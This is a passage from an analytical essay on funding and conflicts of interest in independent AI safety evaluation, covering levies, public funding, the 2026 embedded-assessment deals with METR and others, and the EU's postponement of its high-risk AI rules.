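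The count is striking for years that include the financial crisis, but it can't prove that funding was the cause. A publicly funded regulator with the same staff might have found no more violations. The count doesn't show how many violations there were to punish, investment banking is only one part of what FINRA oversees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission may have handled some cases itself.

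AI developers could also gain influence over their examiner by shaping its tests. Under Hassabis's plan, as Tech Trenches describes it, developers would advise on the first tests, and the body would only "eventually" build secret tests of its own. Hassabis wants independent experts on the board, which should help. But a new body with few staff will depend on the developers' knowledge whoever funds it, so an early budget for its own tests may matter as much as the source of the money.

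### Separating the money from the verdict

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool their money and pay evaluators from the common fund. This would stop an evaluator's fee from depending on its verdict, provided the fund also chose the evaluators. If each developer still chose its own, evaluators would keep competing to please developers.

The sums needed are small by the industry's standards. A 0.2% levy on the revenue of a company that makes $5 billion a year, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, would raise $10 million a year, as much as the US agency's entire reported budget. Developers' inability to pay is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of such a fund.

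Free-riding is a problem for voluntary funding of AI safety work, as it is for voluntary environmental agreements. A company that wants its own models examined soon also has reason to hire someone itself. A compulsory levy would stop the free-riding, but it would need a law and a rule for dividing the charge. A flat fee falls hardest on small developers, while a charge based on revenue makes the largest pay most and could give them the most influence.

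Tech Trenches would fund the body from general taxation. The Bloomberg column also favours government assessors, arguing that a state agency has no commercial conflict of interest and a clearer route from testing to enforcement. An agency can still have political conflicts, especially if its government wants the country's developers to win. It also depends on a legislature that may prefer to spend the money elsewhere, as the small American budget suggests.

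Rules of conduct can supplement any source of funding. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use several evaluation groups, give them the same access as internal safety staff, and let them keep editorial control. With several groups, one that overlooked a problem would risk another finding it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

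Most of these remedies concern where the money comes from. But in Bova and colleagues' model of private regulators, the outcome depended on whether an evaluator kept its payment after missing an unsafe company. A licence that the Department of Commerce could withdraw from a careless assessor would come closest to penalising such misses, if someone checked the assessors' work often enough.

A legal duty to buy an audit can lower its quality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan replies that voluntary testing can be for show, to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both are probably right, which is a reason to specify what a required audit must establish.

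### Promising evaluators before funding them

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to do the same. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on 18 September, it said there was still no settled system for funding independent evaluation. The accord followed on 29 September. METR began work inside Anthropic in October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

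There is little sign that the US government ever considered paying for the evaluators, and Trump had signalled that he meant to leave the companies alone. Anthropic may therefore have paid because it expected no one else to. This could still be a game of chicken in which Anthropic gave in, since hosting a few evaluators is cheap for a company of its size. By paying, Anthropic has reduced the pressure on the government to contribute.

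Money may also have mattered less than secrecy in the bargain. Reuters reported that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. If so, we can infer little about who gave up more from who paid the evaluators' salaries.

Altman's response resembles the conditional strategies in the race models, in which a developer is careful if its rival is. The assessments that followed fit those strategies less well. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Mother Jones notes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, though he welcomes the work and hopes it will lead to something stronger. As with Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, no penalty enforced the commitment. A more charitable explanation is that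 a pilot has to start small. Transluce says it has agreed with OpenAI to aim for a fuller assessment, with deeper access, in early 2027.

The threat of legislation could also explain the promises, since several bills on independent assessment were already under discussion. But in the simplest bargaining model, a firm makes a voluntary agreement to avoid a law, and both companies endorsed California's auditor laws. They could still have hoped to steer lawmakers away from stricter laws.

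Other explanations do not require a bargaining model. The summer's security incidents had damaged both companies' reputations, and researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about existential threats. Accenture also advises businesses that buy AI, so its involvement may reassure Anthropic's customers. For OpenAI, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* emphasizes political pressure. California's lawsuit against the company, filed in the same week as the November announcement, cannot have prompted the plan, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalizing the contracts. OpenAI itself linked the assessments to the accord.

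The companies' later behaviour could help to separate these explanations. If they kept paying after public attention had faded and no bill was close to passing, the best explanation would seem to be that developers themselves benefit from evaluation. If they reduced access as soon as the federal bills failed, the threat of a law would seem more important.

### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

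The European Union's AI Act puts most of the cost of compliance on companies that sell AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring. Their duties under the Act's rules for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The amendment postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

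Suppose a duty costs a company 15 and is worth 8 to it and 12 to the regulator. At a discount rate of 10%, a 16-month delay saves the company about 0.8, while the regulator loses about 1.4. People harmed by an unsafe system in the meantime bear part of that loss. Companies that had already paid to comply save nothing, and they may be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

The episode looks like the hold-up problem described earlier, in which firms do not invest and the regulator then drops the rule. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. But when the European Commission proposed the delay that November, it said the reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. Without those standards, companies could not easily invest in complying.

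A third explanation is fear of losing ground to the United States and China, which would have given the Commission a motive to relent even if every company had been ready. The three explanations can overlap, since industry experts help write the standards and some companies may have welcomed the lack of progress.

The best evidence of whether companies were holding out would be records of what they spent on compliance before the postponement. Those that had done everything possible without the standards probably were not. The new deadlines will provide another test, because companies that asked for more time after the standards were complete would find it much harder to blame the Commission.
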